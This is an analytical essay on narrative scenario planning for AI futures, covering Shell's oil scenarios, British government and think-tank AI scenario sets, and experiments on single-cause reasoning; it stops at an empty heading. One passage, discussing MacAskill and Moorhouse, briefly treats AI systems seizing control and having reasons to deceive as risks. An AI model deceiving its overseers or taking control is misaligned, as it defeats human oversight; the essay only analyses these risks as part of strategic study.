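# Narrative scenarios in AI strategy and the problem of many simultaneous changes

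## What scenarios are, and what is said against them

A scenario describes a possible future and how it comes about. People write scenarios to think or plan with, not necessarily to predict. Military strategists began using them in the 1950s, oil companies took them up around 1970, and people who plan for advanced AI now write them too. Examples include AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's story of AI development, and the British government's AI Scenarios 2030. Critics object that people writing a story tend to focus on one main cause and neglect changes that happen at the same time and affect each other.

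Many later writers start from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 definition of scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events built to draw attention to causal processes and decision points. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, think it is probably the most widely accepted definition. It does not require the events to have a single cause.

Spaniol and Rowland also searched the scenario-planning literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", kept 77 definitions out of 405 hits, and counted the words in them. "Future" appears in 53 of the 77. They used the most common words to build a composite definition, in which a scenario concerns the future and outside forces, is plausible and consistent, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. "Story", "plausible" and "consistent" are among the seven most common terms, while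 neither "cause" nor "interaction" is on the list of 26. Counting words is a crude test, and at least one of the definitions they quote does mention the interaction of several variables, but the count gives a fair idea of what planners mean by a scenario.

A narrative scenario describes the future as a sequence of causally linked events. A single-path scenario is a narrative scenario that follows one course of events, perhaps with a late branch, as AI 2027 does. A scenario set is a group of scenarios designed to differ from one another and to be used together. A driver is a factor that shapes the future, such as AI capability or international cooperation. A fixed assumption is a driver that the writer holds constant, whether or not they say so.

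An interaction occurs when the effect of one driver depends on the state of another. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives an example from his time as a planner at Royal Dutch Shell. Around 1971 his team sorted the oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil income at home. Large reserves would lead to high production only where the government could use the money. Saudi Arabia had large reserves but little use for more revenue, while Indonesia had a large population, an enormous need for funds, and limited reserves. Wack wrote that the growth in demand in Shell's standard forecast might have come about if Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's oil. An analyst who looked only at reserves would have expected that growth no matter which country owned the oil.

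### From RAND to the workshop

Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the United States Air Force. According to Millett's short history in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and so convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. He attached no probabilities to them. The word "scenario" came from theatre and film. Spaniol and Rowland repeat one account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized making a story or myth more than forecasting.

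In the 1960s two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, asked Kahn whether the method would work for business. According to Millett, both changed it from describing a path from the present to the future to describing several alternative end states, regardless of how the world might reach them. Wack worked with Ted Newland at Shell, and the Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Wack, a former magazine editor, as intent on telling plausible stories about the company's surroundings. Peter Schwartz learned the method at Shell and at the consultancy SRI International. He co-founded the Global Business Network in 1988 and wrote *The Art of the Long View*, the book that spread the method.

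The tradition that runs from Wack to Schwartz is called intuitive logics. A group meets in a workshop, picks the most important uncertainties and builds a few stories from them, typically by crossing two uncertainties to make a grid of four scenarios. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, considered this grid a very good technique but observed that consultants and organisations had made it the default for all their scenario work. Roth et al. (2024), in *n factorial scenarios*, repeat a caution from Durance and Godet that scenario building can drift towards overly simple procedures.

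Two of Kahn's RAND colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised a different approach called cross-impact analysis, a family of methods that scores how each driver affects every other and then looks for combinations that fit together. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, turned the idea into software, and its teams worked with up to 24 drivers and gave probabilities to the possible states of each. A French tradition, *la prospective*, focuses on preferred futures. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another scholar's phrase for the resulting mass of techniques, "methodological chaos". Spaniol and Rowland reply that, whatever the state of the methods, there is little real confusion about what a scenario is.

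The workshop and probabilistic schools disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The workshop planners hold that a team should treat its scenarios as equally likely, so that it prepares for each of them. They add that a probability suggests a precision nobody has, and that groups can usually agree on what is plausible but rarely on what is probable. A colleague recalled that Wack regarded probability analysis as "an enemy to thinking". Millett answers that executives in practice favor the scenarios they find interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. He argues that having to name a probability forces people to explain their reasons and exposes hidden assumptions. Millett had a stake in the matter, since he managed Battelle's software and ran about a hundred projects with it, but he recommends probabilities only where a team has the time, the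 budget and the taste for them.

### Plausible, consistent, probable

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing three standards. A scenario is plausible if it could happen. It is internally consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives an example of an inconsistent scenario, in which an oil embargo stays in force after the cartel behind it has split. Probability is a matter of degree, and only probability gives a planner reason to weight one scenario more than another.

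A scenario can be internally consistent and still be of little use. Wack thought Shell's 1971 scenarios were each consistent and together covered a wide range of futures, yet top managers could do nothing with them. He believed this was because they presented raw uncertainties without explaining what lay behind them. One scenario was Shell's ordinary forecast, and the other three each started from a different change. In the second, the tax that producer governments took on each barrel tripled, which led to lower growth and weak oil demand. In the third, economic growth was half as high, which limited the rise in oil prices and in the governments' take. The fourth assumed more demand for coal and nuclear power at the expense of oil.

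Apart from the ordinary forecast, each of the four scenarios was close to a single-driver plot, in which one driver changes and the others follow it or stay the same. All four also took it as given that the producer governments would raise their take when they renegotiated their agreement with the oil companies in 1975. A check for contradictions would have found nothing wrong with the plots or the shared assumption.

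The following year, Shell's planners described a scenario that was consistent but improbable, which they called "three miracles". In it, the supply of oil grew so much that nothing had to change. Oil companies would have to find very large reserves in every producing region. Producer governments would have to pump as much as their customers wanted, and bank money that inflation would erode. And because there would be no spare capacity, the scenario required that there be no war in the Middle East, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand. Shell's staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in any one region, and very small in all of them together.

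That last judgement follows from multiplying the probabilities, if the regions are independent. Three regions at 30% each give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. (Three is only for illustration; Wack does not give the number.) If the regions are not independent, for instance because a better drilling technique would raise the odds everywhere at once, the joint probability is higher. In general, the probability of A and B together is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and the second factor depends on how A and B interact. So nobody can work out how likely a combined future is from the likelihood of its parts alone.

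Plausibility is the loosest of the three standards. Wack calls the three miracles "extremely unlikely" and, a few lines later, calls the production figures impossible. He accepted an implausible scenario because it was meant to show managers who wanted business as usual what that would require.

### Why AI makes the problem harder

Shell's planners had to follow changes among producers, consumers and rival fuels at once, but AI may bring more changes at the same time. The fullest argument for this is in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

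MacAskill and Moorhouse reason from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends they cite, models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect while AI contributes little to research. Once AI's contribution matches the human one, though, total research effort begins to grow at something like the AI rate, and technological progress speeds up with it. The conclusion depends on those trends lasting until that point, and on extra research effort turning into technology. They grant that some fields, such as high-energy physics and drug development, would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

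To show what a century of progress in a decade would be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" replays the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his answer to Khrushchev. People would not think ten times faster, though, and legislatures would still meet on their usual calendars. Some drivers would therefore speed up more than others, and a scenario that speeds up technology and assumes the rest of the world keeps pace misses this.

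MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many challenges within this short period, including AI systems that seize control, new weapons, the concentration of power in a few hands, the moral and legal status of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and damage to the public's ability to reason. Nine such challenges form 36 pairs, any of which might interact. They discuss one pair at some length. Granting AI systems rights could make a takeover easier, since the systems would start with more power, and concern for their welfare could rule out some methods of controlling them. On the other hand, AI systems that can pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive anyone. Whether rights raise or lower the risk of takeover therefore depends on other things, including the systems' goals. In another case, AI speeds up industry, which then builds the power stations and chips that speed up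 AI.

In the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call an "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either solves the problem of aligning AI with human interests and then uses AI to solve the rest, or fails and loses everything. That argument has the structure of a single-driver plot. Their own account only partly avoids that structure. It includes many consequences, but nearly all of them follow from one cause, the automation of research, and they mostly discuss the challenges one at a time.

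### The charge and the reply

There are at least four other ways to study a future like this:

- Systematic combination lists the possible states of each driver and searches for the combinations that fit together.
- Quantitative models express the links between drivers as equations and compute what follows.
- Wargames, and their discussion-based form, the tabletop exercise, have people play the opposing or interacting actors, so that the outcome follows from their moves.
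- Structured elicitation collects experts' judgements, usually as probabilities, under rules meant to reduce bias.

Alternatives to narrative scenarios can also leave out interactions, so a fault in scenarios is a reason to prefer an alternative only if it does better on the same point.

The objection to stories is that they leave out changes that interact. Readers will not follow or believe a story unless it is coherent. Coherence favours one main cause, because a chain of events with one source is easier to write and follow than several chains that cross.

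The claim about coherence is hard to dispute, and planners have written it into their own definitions. The inference from coherence to a single cause is much weaker. Consistency requires only that the parts of a story do not contradict one another, and a story with five causes can meet that test as well as a story with one. Shell's 1972 scenarios are evidence for this. After the 1971 set failed to impress, the planners studied each group of actors and how its interests affected the others, and based the new stories on that analysis. Writers may also analyze an interaction but leave it out of the story, or include it in some stories of a set but not others, so a story with one main cause does not prove that its writers overlooked the rest.

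Defenders of scenarios also reply, more generally, that the purpose was never prediction. The Harvard Business Review says this of Shell, and Wack wrote that after 1972 his real aim was to change how managers pictured the world. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) makes the current case. It credits scenarios with countering narrow thinking and overconfidence and with encouraging systems thinking, though Abdelwahed and colleagues consider the evidence on bias mixed. One of its examples comes from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team from outside the leadership wrote three futures that took commercial spaceflight seriously. In 2006 the leaders rejected them, many thinking commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and wrote alternatives closer to what they already believed. One of the rejected ideas,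 that the centre could act as an integrator of commercial and international partners, later shaped its alliances. A long-serving NASA insider led the study, so its evidence is only suggestive.

The reply works well against the complaint that a scenario did not come true, but less well against the charge about interactions. If scenarios exist to widen thinking, a scenario in which only one thing changes falls short by the defenders' own standard. A set of scenarios can make up for some of this, since one story may show what another leaves out, and Spaniol and Rowland's composite definition requires a set. A single-path scenario has to cover the interactions in its one story or leave them out.

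## How drivers are chosen and how many combinations are left out

The number of interactions a set of scenarios shows depends on which drivers the planners vary and which combinations they write up. In a typical workshop, planners choose both in a few hours, before anyone has written a story.

### From a long list to four stories

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explains how to run such a workshop. The group first lists what it thinks is driving change, under headings such as political, economic and technological. It then charts each driver by how important it is to the policy and how certain its outcome is. From the drivers that are both important and uncertain, ideally ten or more, the group makes scales with opposite outcomes at the two ends, and sorts the scales into two clusters. The clusters become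 the axes of a 2×2 grid, and participants describe, name and write up the future in each quadrant. The workshop needs at least eight to twelve people and four to five hours, including about one hour for the axes.

The first drivers to be left out are those that no participant thinks of. GO-Science warns about this and suggests inviting outside experts or preparing a list of drivers in advance.

The ranking removes more combinations. GO-Science tells groups to act now on drivers that are important and certain, to track those that are uncertain but less important, and to "park" the rest. An important and certain driver then becomes a fixed assumption in all four stories. The group also rates drivers one at a time, although some matter only in combination. Suppose the worry is that people will trust AI wrongly, either by relying on systems that fail or by refusing to use systems that work. If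 AI is as likely to be reliable as not, knowing only that people trust it does not help predict whether they are right to. Knowing only that AI is reliable does not help either, if people are as likely to trust it as not. A group that rates the two drivers separately could put both near the bottom of the chart, although together they determine whether people trust AI wrongly.

The United Nations Development Programme's guide to the grid gives advice that would catch some of these cases. It tells planners to look at how drivers influence one another, because a driver with many links often has a high impact. GO-Science wants the two axes to be independent, because if two drivers always rise and fall together, two of the four quadrants describe worlds that cannot happen. But two drivers can interact without influencing each other. In Wack's oil example, a country's population does not affect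 the size of its reserves, yet the effect of the reserves on production depends on how much money the population needs. A grid with independent axes is therefore a good way to show an interaction, but it can show only one.

Clustering drivers hides how they can vary separately within a cluster. One of UNDP's example axes, the pace of AI adoption, runs from "rapid, equitable adoption" to "slow, uneven adoption". A grid with this axis leaves out AI that spreads quickly but unevenly.

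Ten uncertain drivers with two possible outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways. If a group sorts them into two clusters, all the drivers in a cluster change together, so the grid includes only four of these combinations. If the group instead picks two drivers and sets the other eight aside, as in UNDP's version, each quadrant covers 256 combinations, and the writers choose one.

A set of n drivers with k possible states each has kⁿ combinations and n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interact, so ten drivers make 45 pairs. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs, but it exaggerates what is lost by leaving combinations out, because some contradict themselves and many differ by only one step on one driver. Pairs are a better guide to missing interactions. To see whether one driver's effect depends on another, a reader needs four cases: both low, both high, and each high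 while the other is low.

### The British government's first AI scenarios

GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and published them in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that the team consulted more than 70 experts and combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, which checks the possible states of drivers against one another, instead of using the 2×2 grid.

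The team clustered 27 uncertain factors into five, which reduced the number of pairs from 351 to ten. The five were AI capability, ownership and access, safety, the level of use, and geopolitics. The team gave each two extreme outcomes, which it called "an unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to reach a manageable number. This made 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted, which produced five final combinations that the team judged diverse and interesting enough. The writers then put back the detail and scored each story from 1 to 5 on the five scales.

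If the judgements are right, a consistency check removes only futures that could not happen. The vote, however, removed eight combinations that had all passed the check. Interest was one of the voting criteria, so Millett's complaint that executives favour the scenarios they find interesting could apply to experts too.

GO-Science also excluded largely benign scenarios and new British government policies from the start, so that departments could test their own policies against a set of difficult worlds. It openly stated its assumption that British policy would stay fixed.

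### The 2026 set and the test for a single driver

The second set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), has six drivers because peer reviewers pointed out that the old "use" scale combined how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. The six drivers form 15 pairs. Each driver now has a five-point scale, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. GO-Science did not search through all of them. Four of the five new stories are based on the 2023 ones, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, was added to balance risks with opportunities.

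Even at a capability score of 1, AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026, so a score of 1 does not mean zero. A high score on distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that the public can afford the best systems. A high score on security means that AI stays under human control and that misuse is less frequent and less severe.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
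|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the headings of the five narratives. An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 on distribution.

GO-Science groups the stories by whether capability progress slows, continues or takes off, and attributes the differences within each group to the other uncertainties. If capability were the only driver, the other scores would rise or fall steadily with it. Labour displacement comes closest, averaging 2 in the slow stories, 3 in the middle ones and 5 in Take-Off, while adoption averages 2, then 4.5, then 4. The correlation with capability, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.76 for displacement, 0.67 for adoption and −0.64 for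 distribution, but only about −0.3 for security and cooperation. With five cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance, and none does. Even that test is lenient here, because GO-Science chose both the cases and the scores, so the correlations measure what the writers thought goes together.

The stories that share a capability score are better evidence. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability and differ on all five other scales. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 and also differ on the other five, although GO-Science describes what AI can do in almost the same words in each. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that people can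 do remotely, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Capability does not determine which of these happens, so the set as a whole does not depend on a single driver.

Some of the narratives also contain interactions between drivers. In Transformation Economy, job losses cut consumer spending and much of the profit from AI goes abroad, so Britain loses nearly all the growth it expected. In Take-Off, even more people lose their jobs, yet the economy grows fast because investment booms and asset owners spend heavily on luxuries. In these scenarios, the effect of job losses on growth depends on who receives the profits and what they do with them.

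Take-Off is the only story at capability 5, which is a weakness of the set because the story also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Readers cannot see what the same AI would do in a world that cooperated, or where developers had learned to control it. The 2023 set had two stories at capability 5. Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 1 on safety and 2 on use, and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 4 on safety and 5 on use. GO-Science merged them because they overlapped, which removed the set's only case of highly capable AI that few people use.

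GO-Science says the new scenarios "generally assume that higher capability is likely to drive higher adoption", because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. None of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, although GO-Science says this could happen if access is limited or if organisations, laws and culture get in the way, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

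Counting a score of 1 or 2 as low and 4 or 5 as high gives a rough measure of what else is missing. Each of the 15 pairs of drivers then has four possible combinations, 60 in all, and the five stories contain 34 of them. No pair appears in all four combinations. Some gaps are harmless, since it is hard to imagine AI displacing most office workers when few firms use it. Others matter more, such as high capability with strong security, or low capability with close cooperation.

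The team considered far more interactions than the stories show. Its evidence annex covers 13 of the 15 pairs. For instance, the team notes that people may give secure systems more autonomy and so lose more jobs to them. The two pairs missing from the annex are displacement with distribution and displacement with cooperation. Yet displacement and cooperation move in opposite directions across the five stories, with a correlation of −0.76, as strong as the one between displacement and capability. Someone who read only the stories might conclude that international cooperation protects jobs. GO-Science does not argue this, and the pattern may well be an accident of having only five cases.

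The five scenarios can show that their writers consider a combination believable, such as very capable AI with little job loss, but not how likely it is or which of several changes produced the result. They also hold British policy fixed, which leaves out how policy and the other changes would affect each other. For example, both Transformation Economy and Take-Off include mass protests against AI, but no British government responds to them. GO-Science acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to major government intervention, which is outside the scenarios' scope.

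### Other ways of choosing drivers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, says it began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped some as "upstream" because they work mainly through other parameters, and some as "downstream" because they mainly follow from others. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers and form 36 pairs.

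CFG's staff went through pairs and triplets of answers and removed the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten narratives, revised these with a panel of 20 experts, and ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings. The published version, *The future of AI*, presents only two main variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop it.

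The two downstream parameters that most affect ordinary life are how many people use AI and how many lose their jobs to it. CFG reasoned that uptake depends on what the systems can do, who builds them, how safe they are and how hard developers compete. But in CFG's own Plateau scenario, slow adoption also helps to cause slow progress. AI spreads slowly through businesses, the promised economic transformation does not arrive, and investors stop paying for huge new training facilities. A filter for independent causes suits a chain of events better than a loop, and here it led CFG to treat uptake as a result when it is also a cause.

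CFG left out some combinations that were possible. It excluded a world where anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also excluded an all-out AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario is close to that combination, with slow progress, rival American and Chinese spheres of influence, and frequent cyberattacks by states. CFG defines a race more strictly, requiring a very large national project on each side. Still, the two teams used similar checks and reached nearly opposite judgements on similar combinations, and CFG notes that judgements of plausibility vary from person to person.

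CFG's scenarios also differ in speed. The computing power used for the largest training run starts out growing 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Diplomacy and Arms Race are useful to compare because they start at the same rate and differ in what governments do. CFG's staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts on its panel thought a long standoff more likely, so Arms Race now has an ending for each.

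Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, argues for varying drivers together. It calls these drivers strategic parameters, meaning features of the world that determine which policies are appropriate or possible. Its minimal example combines three possible dates for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks, with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Considered separately, a later date may seem better than an early one, and an easy safety problem better than a hard one. But a late date may not be better when safety is easy, because people might then prefer to have the benefits sooner. The group calls this a combination effect, which someone studying each parameter alone would miss.

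Larger studies have had trouble accounting for interactions between parameters. Convergence Analysis estimates that straightforward reasoning can handle about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take. It reports that Hua and Belfield, in a paper on European competition law, chose parameters with 486 combinations and then assessed the law against nearly every parameter separately. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts, used a computer to find clusters in the answers, and wrote up four scenarios. That method keeps links between parameters, but those links reflect the experts' beliefs.

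### Different methods, and how much readers can absorb

The choice of method affects which futures a team ends up with. In 2009 Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz took the drivers and interviews from a finished project on the future of civil society and had volunteers work through them again with four methods. The volunteers used the 2×2 grid and the archetype method, which starts from four standard patterns that UNDP lists as baseline, collapse, new equilibrium and transformation. They also used causal layered analysis, which looks for the beliefs and myths beneath an issue, and the Manoa approach, which works outwards from several emerging changes at once.

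The four methods led to different stories and insights, and the participants had noticeably different experiences of the work. The exercise was exploratory and did not measure which method preserved the most interactions. The people and the facilitation may explain some of the differences. But the group had the same material each time, so the evidence alone did not determine what it wrote. Many other methods exist, and Bishop, Hines and Collins counted 23 variations in *The Current state of scenario development*.

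Planners justify small sets of scenarios by arguing that readers cannot use large ones. CFG aimed for about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming its readers, and GO-Science's manual warns that there are always more scenarios than an exercise can reasonably include. The use of the 2026 scenarios gives this argument some support. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning, it treated high AI capability as given and used only three of the five, leaving out the two in which progress slows. Even five seems to have been more than the department wanted, and its cut narrowed the range of AI capability it considered.

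Readers' limited attention is a good reason to write few stories, but it does not explain which ones to write, and a small set can cover more pairs of drivers than GO-Science's does. If each driver is either high or low, six stories can show every pair of drivers in all four combinations for up to ten drivers, whereas five stories can do this for at most four. In the first of the six stories, every driver is low. In the other five, each driver is high in exactly three stories, and no two drivers are high in the same three. This works for up to ten drivers because there are ten ways to choose three stories out of five. Any two such choices overlap, so each pair of drivers is high together in at least one story. The choices also differ, so each driver is high in some story where the other is low. Both are low in the first story.

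With real drivers, some of the required combinations would make no sense, and the writers would have to skip them or substitute similar ones. Several drivers would also change at once between any two of the six stories, so a reader could see that the outcomes differed but not which driver was responsible. To separate the effects completely, the writers would have to change one driver at a time, which takes 64 stories for six drivers with two states each.

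## Why a story tends to follow one cause

Once planners have chosen a combination of drivers, small groups write storylines to explain how the world gets there. The storylines give the key events, their order, and the "why" of what happens. George Wright, a management scientist at the University of Strathclyde, lists this as the eighth stage of intuitive logics.

Suppose a scenario begins with a rapid rise in AI capability. The writer asks what happens next and decides that firms automate office work. Unemployment then rises, voters protest, and the government taxes AI companies. Each event follows from the one before it, so a reader can judge each step without keeping the rest of the story in mind. But the tax would also discourage investment in AI and slow the rise in capability, by an amount that would depend on whether other countries had a similar tax. To include this, the writer has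 to return to AI capability and bring in other countries' tax policies, which the story has not mentioned.

In a set with six drivers, such as GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, each driver could affect the other five, which makes 30 possible links. A chain that passes through every driver once uses five of those links, and many of the other 25 may be too weak to matter. A writer can also describe a feedback loop, in which a change comes back to affect its source, by following it through more than one round. For example, capability might drive investment in 2027, and investment might drive capability in 2028. But every extra link takes space and gives the reader more to remember.

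### Reasoning forwards from a cause

Psychologists have studied whether people focus on one cause even when they aren't asked for a story. Most effects have several possible causes. Suppose depression by itself would make 60% of patients lethargic, and other causes, acting independently, would make 30% lethargic. The chance that a depressed patient is lethargic is then 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72%. Someone who thinks only about depression will estimate 60%.

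Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether people overlook alternative causes. Their first experiment involved 265 mental health practitioners on a training course, most of them doctors. One group judged how likely a woman with depression was to be lethargic. The other group reasoned back from the symptom to the disorder. A day later, both groups answered again, this time knowing that no other causes were present.

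That information should lower the prediction, because the symptom can now arise in only one way, and raise the diagnosis, because nothing else could explain the symptom. The practitioners raised their diagnoses but hardly changed their predictions. Two experiments with Brown University students, who answered only one version of each question, had the same result. One was about actions and goals, and the other was about causes that pass something on, as a mother can pass a drug addiction to her baby.

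| Participants | Scale | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, no other causes | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, no other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 practitioners | 1–10 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 75 students | 0–100 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| 63 students | 0–100 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Fernbach and colleagues think people make predictions by simulating how a particular cause would work, and usually simulate only one or a few mechanisms. To diagnose what caused something, people have to compare possible causes. Fernbach told Brown University (2010) that people often "fail to consider hypotheses beyond the one they have in mind".

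A scenario writer who asks what happens next is also simulating how a cause would work, and may likewise neglect other causes. People who do this underestimate how likely the outcome is, which critics of scenarios might not expect. For example, a writer who follows AI progress through to mass unemployment may forget that a financial crash could also cause it, and so make it seem less likely than it is. The experiments do not show whether people notice interactions between causes, since participants only had to remember that other causes existed.

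The participants may also have thought the question was only about lethargy caused by depression, in which case they were right to ignore other causes. Fernbach and colleagues worded the questions to prevent this misreading and consider it unlikely, but they do not rule it out.

They suggest that people may find it easier to consider alternatives if they judge how likely their hypothesis is, given the evidence. Planners could try something similar by starting from an outcome and asking what might have produced it. Wack and Wilson made this possible by moving scenario writing from paths to end states. However, the planners would have invented their end state, while the clinicians were explaining a symptom that the patient already had.

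### One cause or several

People also tend to prefer a single cause when they explain past events. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. That is a sensible choice, since having one disease is usually more likely than having two.

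She then told 144 new participants how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the second. The chance of having the single disease was 50/750, or about 7%. The chance of having both of the others, if they were independent, was (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67%. Although the two-disease explanation was about ten times as likely, 39% of participants chose the single disease.

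Lombrozo compared participants' choices with those of an ideal reasoner who combines a prior belief with the evidence. As a group, the participants gave the evidence about the right weight but behaved as if they had started out thinking the simple explanation four times as likely. If the evidence favours two diseases by 2 to 1, a reasoner with that prior still favours the single disease by 2 to 1, and 67% of participants chose it at those odds. Most could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required calculating a joint probability.

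Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have affected what people remembered. In another experiment, 108 participants watched slides of healthy and sick aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. When the evidence favoured two diseases by 2 to 1, those who had chosen the single disease guessed that 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen the two diseases guessed 8%. The true figure was 7%.

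The preference for a single disease mostly disappeared when Lombrozo told participants how many aliens had both diseases. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the earlier experiment. Scenario writers have to judge combinations without such figures, because nobody can look up how often rapid AI progress coincides with close international cooperation.

*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) measured simplicity by the number of causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. By that measure, a story with twenty events is simple if they all go back to one starting point, such as the automation of AI research. The story stays just as simple if an AI race leads to a war, but a war over an old border dispute would add an unexplained cause. A preference for this kind of simplicity would discourage writers from including independent developments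 that happen at the same time, but not from writing long or eventful scenarios.

Other experiments, however, show that people sometimes prefer two causes to one. *Heuristics Used in Reasoning with Multiple Causes and Effects* (Ahn and Nosek, 1998) describes an experiment by Leddo, Abelson and Gross (1984) in which participants read a story about a student called John deciding to attend Dartmouth College. They rated the explanation that John wanted a prestigious college and that Dartmouth offered a good course in his subject as more likely than either reason alone. This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, since two things can never be more likely to both be true than either one is to be true.

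The participants may have judged how likely John was to choose Dartmouth given the two reasons, rather than how likely the two reasons were given that he chose it. A second reason does make the choice more likely, so that answer would not be a mistake. Leddo and colleagues rejected this interpretation. They argued that if participants had reversed the question, a second reason should always have raised the rating, but people rated some pairs below one of the reasons alone when the explanations were unusual. Ahn and Nosek reply that the two reasons also have to fit together. They cite Ahn and Bailenson (1996), who found that the effect was larger when the two explanations made a more coherent story.

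The alien experiments and the Dartmouth experiment used different causal structures. The alien's two diseases each caused a separate symptom, while John's two reasons both supported the same decision. An experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, supports the idea that this difference matters. People preferred one cause most strongly when the alternative was two causes with separate effects. The preference was modest when the two causes had to combine to produce one effect, and in a third structure people preferred the more complex explanation. The type of outcome also matters. *Conjunctive Explanations of Success and Failure* (McClure, Lalljee and colleagues, 1989) starts from earlier findings that people think joint causes are more probable for successes than for failures.

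People also seem to like explanations of everyday matters that give several causes. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes research by Zemla and colleagues in which participants thought explanations with multiple causes were better than simpler ones. This suggests that readers of scenarios may accept more than one cause.

Readers can welcome several reasons and still overlook how the reasons affect one another. They can find John's two reasons convincing without asking whether a good course matters more to someone who wants prestige. They count the second reason as further support. Ahn and Nosek call this the more-is-better heuristic. A scenario could likewise give automation, high interest rates and a trade war as reasons for unemployment without considering whether high interest rates would stop firms from buying the machines. Two causes that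 have to combine do interact, and the modest preference for one cause in that case suggests that people are mildly reluctant to accept such causes. But none of these experiments asked people to find an interaction for themselves.

### Feedback and delay

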